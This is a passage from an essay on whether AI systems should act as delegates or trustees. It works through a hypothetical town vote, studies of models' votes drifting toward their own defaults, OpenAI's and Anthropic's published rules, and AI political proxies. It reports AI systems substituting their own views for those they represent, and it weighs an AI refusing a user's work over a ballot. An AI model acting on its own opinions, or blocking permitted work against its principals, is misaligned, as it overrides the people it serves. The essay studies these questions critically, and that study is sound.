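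In a second version, the model scored six successive five-year periods, and the researchers multiplied each score by a power of α:

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅

A high α here favors the long term because it makes later periods count almost as much as the first. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model to vote on every proposal without representing any voter, and called this vote its default. The table shows how often votes on the contested topics matched the default.

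| Model | As delegate (%) | As long-term trustee (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |

All four models moved toward their own opinions when they acted as trustees. For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The shift was concentrated in some groups of voters. Agreement with the model's default rose from 19 to nearly 62 percent among Republican profiles but fell from 92 to 86 percent among Democratic ones. It rose from 54 to 76 percent among voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 percent among those earning over $100,000.

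These shifts may not all be bias. A poor Republican may gain from a public pension that she opposes on principle. But some of the prompts defined a person's benefit in terms such as money, relationships and career, which leaves little room for someone who would accept a loss to live by her principles. Like Burke, the model had to separate people's interests from their opinions, and on contested topics the result looked a lot like the model's own view.

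On the topics where experts agree, trustees mostly moved toward expert opinion, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to almost 100. This is the experiment's best evidence for AI trustees, but it does little to show that they drew on expert knowledge. The models' own opinions nearly always matched the experts' on these topics, so a trustee that simply voted its own opinion would vote the same way.

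The trustees' votes could also depend heavily on wording. GPT-4o mini's trustee voted to allow genetically modified food every time, but when the proposal was to ban it, the trustee voted for the ban 97 percent of the time. Fulay and colleagues suspected this model was not capable enough for the trustee's task.

The voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates voted as real people would or whether the trustees served anyone's interest. Newer models have also replaced all four. The larger model from each company showed a wider gap between the two roles than the smaller one, but for Claude the gap on contested topics was 15 points in the larger model and 13 in the smaller. That difference is too small to predict the drift of more capable models.

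Even so, the experiment strengthens the main objection to refusing. People disagree about data centers, and an AI that judged the town's interest for itself might apply the same default view in Eastbrook and every other town. Fulay and colleagues warned that a general shift toward trustee-like AI could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide the models. An AI that relied only on the ballot result would avoid much of this risk, as long as the result was clear.

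### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

AI companies have written rules about whose instructions their models should follow, and OpenAI calls its system the chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users, and that each instruction has a level of authority that settles conflicts. In Eastbrook the project manager is the user. The council is none of these, so its signature is evidence that the company may enter the land rather than an instruction, and the AI can weigh it like other evidence.

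The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* relied on the chain of command to settle conflicts between the company's goals. OpenAI published the current version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations that their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five core values, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care seems to cover the residents of Eastbrook.

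Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Several of the provisions he describes support questioning the agreement first. A model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. It should report disagreements with decisions and should not get around a prohibition by handing the task to someone else. OpenAI also now puts more emphasis on obeying the law among the rules users cannot override, which matters if the ballot was binding.

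Other provisions favor the manager. On Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI wants a model to warn people about a bad decision but not to substitute its own judgment. Users can now explicitly override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The manager could therefore probably tell the AI to stop reporting local objections, though another rule might still require it to mention a legal problem.

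It is unclear how far these values protect people who are not giving the AI instructions. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. If "people" includes the residents, helping a company override their vote conflicts with that value, but if it mainly means the user, the AI serves the value by starting work for the manager. A ballot that the user has lost would be a good test case for OpenAI to publish.

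Anthropic's rules also begin with who may direct the model. *Claude's Constitution* is the company's final authority on how it wants its Claude models to behave, though Anthropic accepts that they may not always follow it. Critics writing in Lawfare object that the hierarchy of "principals", the parties Claude acts for, leaves Anthropic with ultimate authority and gives little detail on what this means for developers and users. Another critic, Yuval Shany, notes that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of its customers (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

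Anthropic places a high priority on Claude not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Legitimacy here concerns who may supervise and correct the model, so an AI could fell Eastbrook's wood without undermining that oversight. The AI must separately judge whether the council had the power to sign and used that power properly.

The critics in Lawfare also argue that Anthropic borrows the symbolic authority of public law for a corporate product. Their complaint applies to refusal too. If Claude refused to act on the council's consent because its constitution favored the voters, the project would be stopped by a rule from a company that Eastbrook had never elected. A rule requiring the AI to go ahead would have the same problem. But a rule of asking the responsible people leaves more of the decision with the manager, the council and the courts, which is a good reason for AI companies to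 prefer it.

### AI as the citizen's own representative

An AI might also represent the residents themselves. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine a personal AI that learns someone's political views from past votes and conversations, then helps them decide how to vote or, more speculatively, casts the vote itself. It would need to ask the person only when it was unsure of their position. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, and millions of proxies might debate and vote on laws together.

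Such a proxy is a delegate that may act on its guess about what its owner would want, as looser mandate theorists allow representatives to do for their constituents. Schneier and Sanders suggest that it could check its guesses with its owner, who would decide how often it should ask. They also propose AI representatives for children, animals and future generations. The representatives of animals and future generations, at least, would have to be trustees, because those groups cannot tell a proxy what they want.

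Schneier and Sanders warn that a proxy could misread its owner, favor the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They worry most that people would lose the habit of democracy, because people form political opinions partly by arguing with each other. If Eastbrook's residents had left the data center question to their proxies, many might never have formed a view about it.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that has tried something similar on a small scale. An AI agent interviews each user and keeps a written record of their views. It can join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion in the user's name and rank the statements that agents propose as a common position. Users can read and change anything their agent has written. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the paper was written.

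The researchers compared opinions that agents wrote from their records alone with opinions written after an interview on the topic. On a similarity scale where 1 means almost identical, opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745 when written from records and 0.649 when written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with the same phrase. The agents may have filled gaps with the model's own defaults, much as the trustees did in the earlier experiment, although this time they were trying to be faithful delegates. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views.

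Longer records didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Users also rarely caught mistakes. Only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one, even though the site sent weekly emails inviting them to check. Low and colleagues concluded that the site should make corrections easier and, more importantly, reduce the need for them.

Suppose Eastbrook's 58 percent had come from proxies of this kind. If more than nine in ten residents had never looked at what their proxy did, the result might reflect a few AI models' predictions about them, so the company's AI would have less reason to hold back the felling crew. A delegate theorist should not treat the result as an instruction until residents had at least had a real chance to see and change their votes. The result would still be worth mentioning to the manager, as a poll would be.
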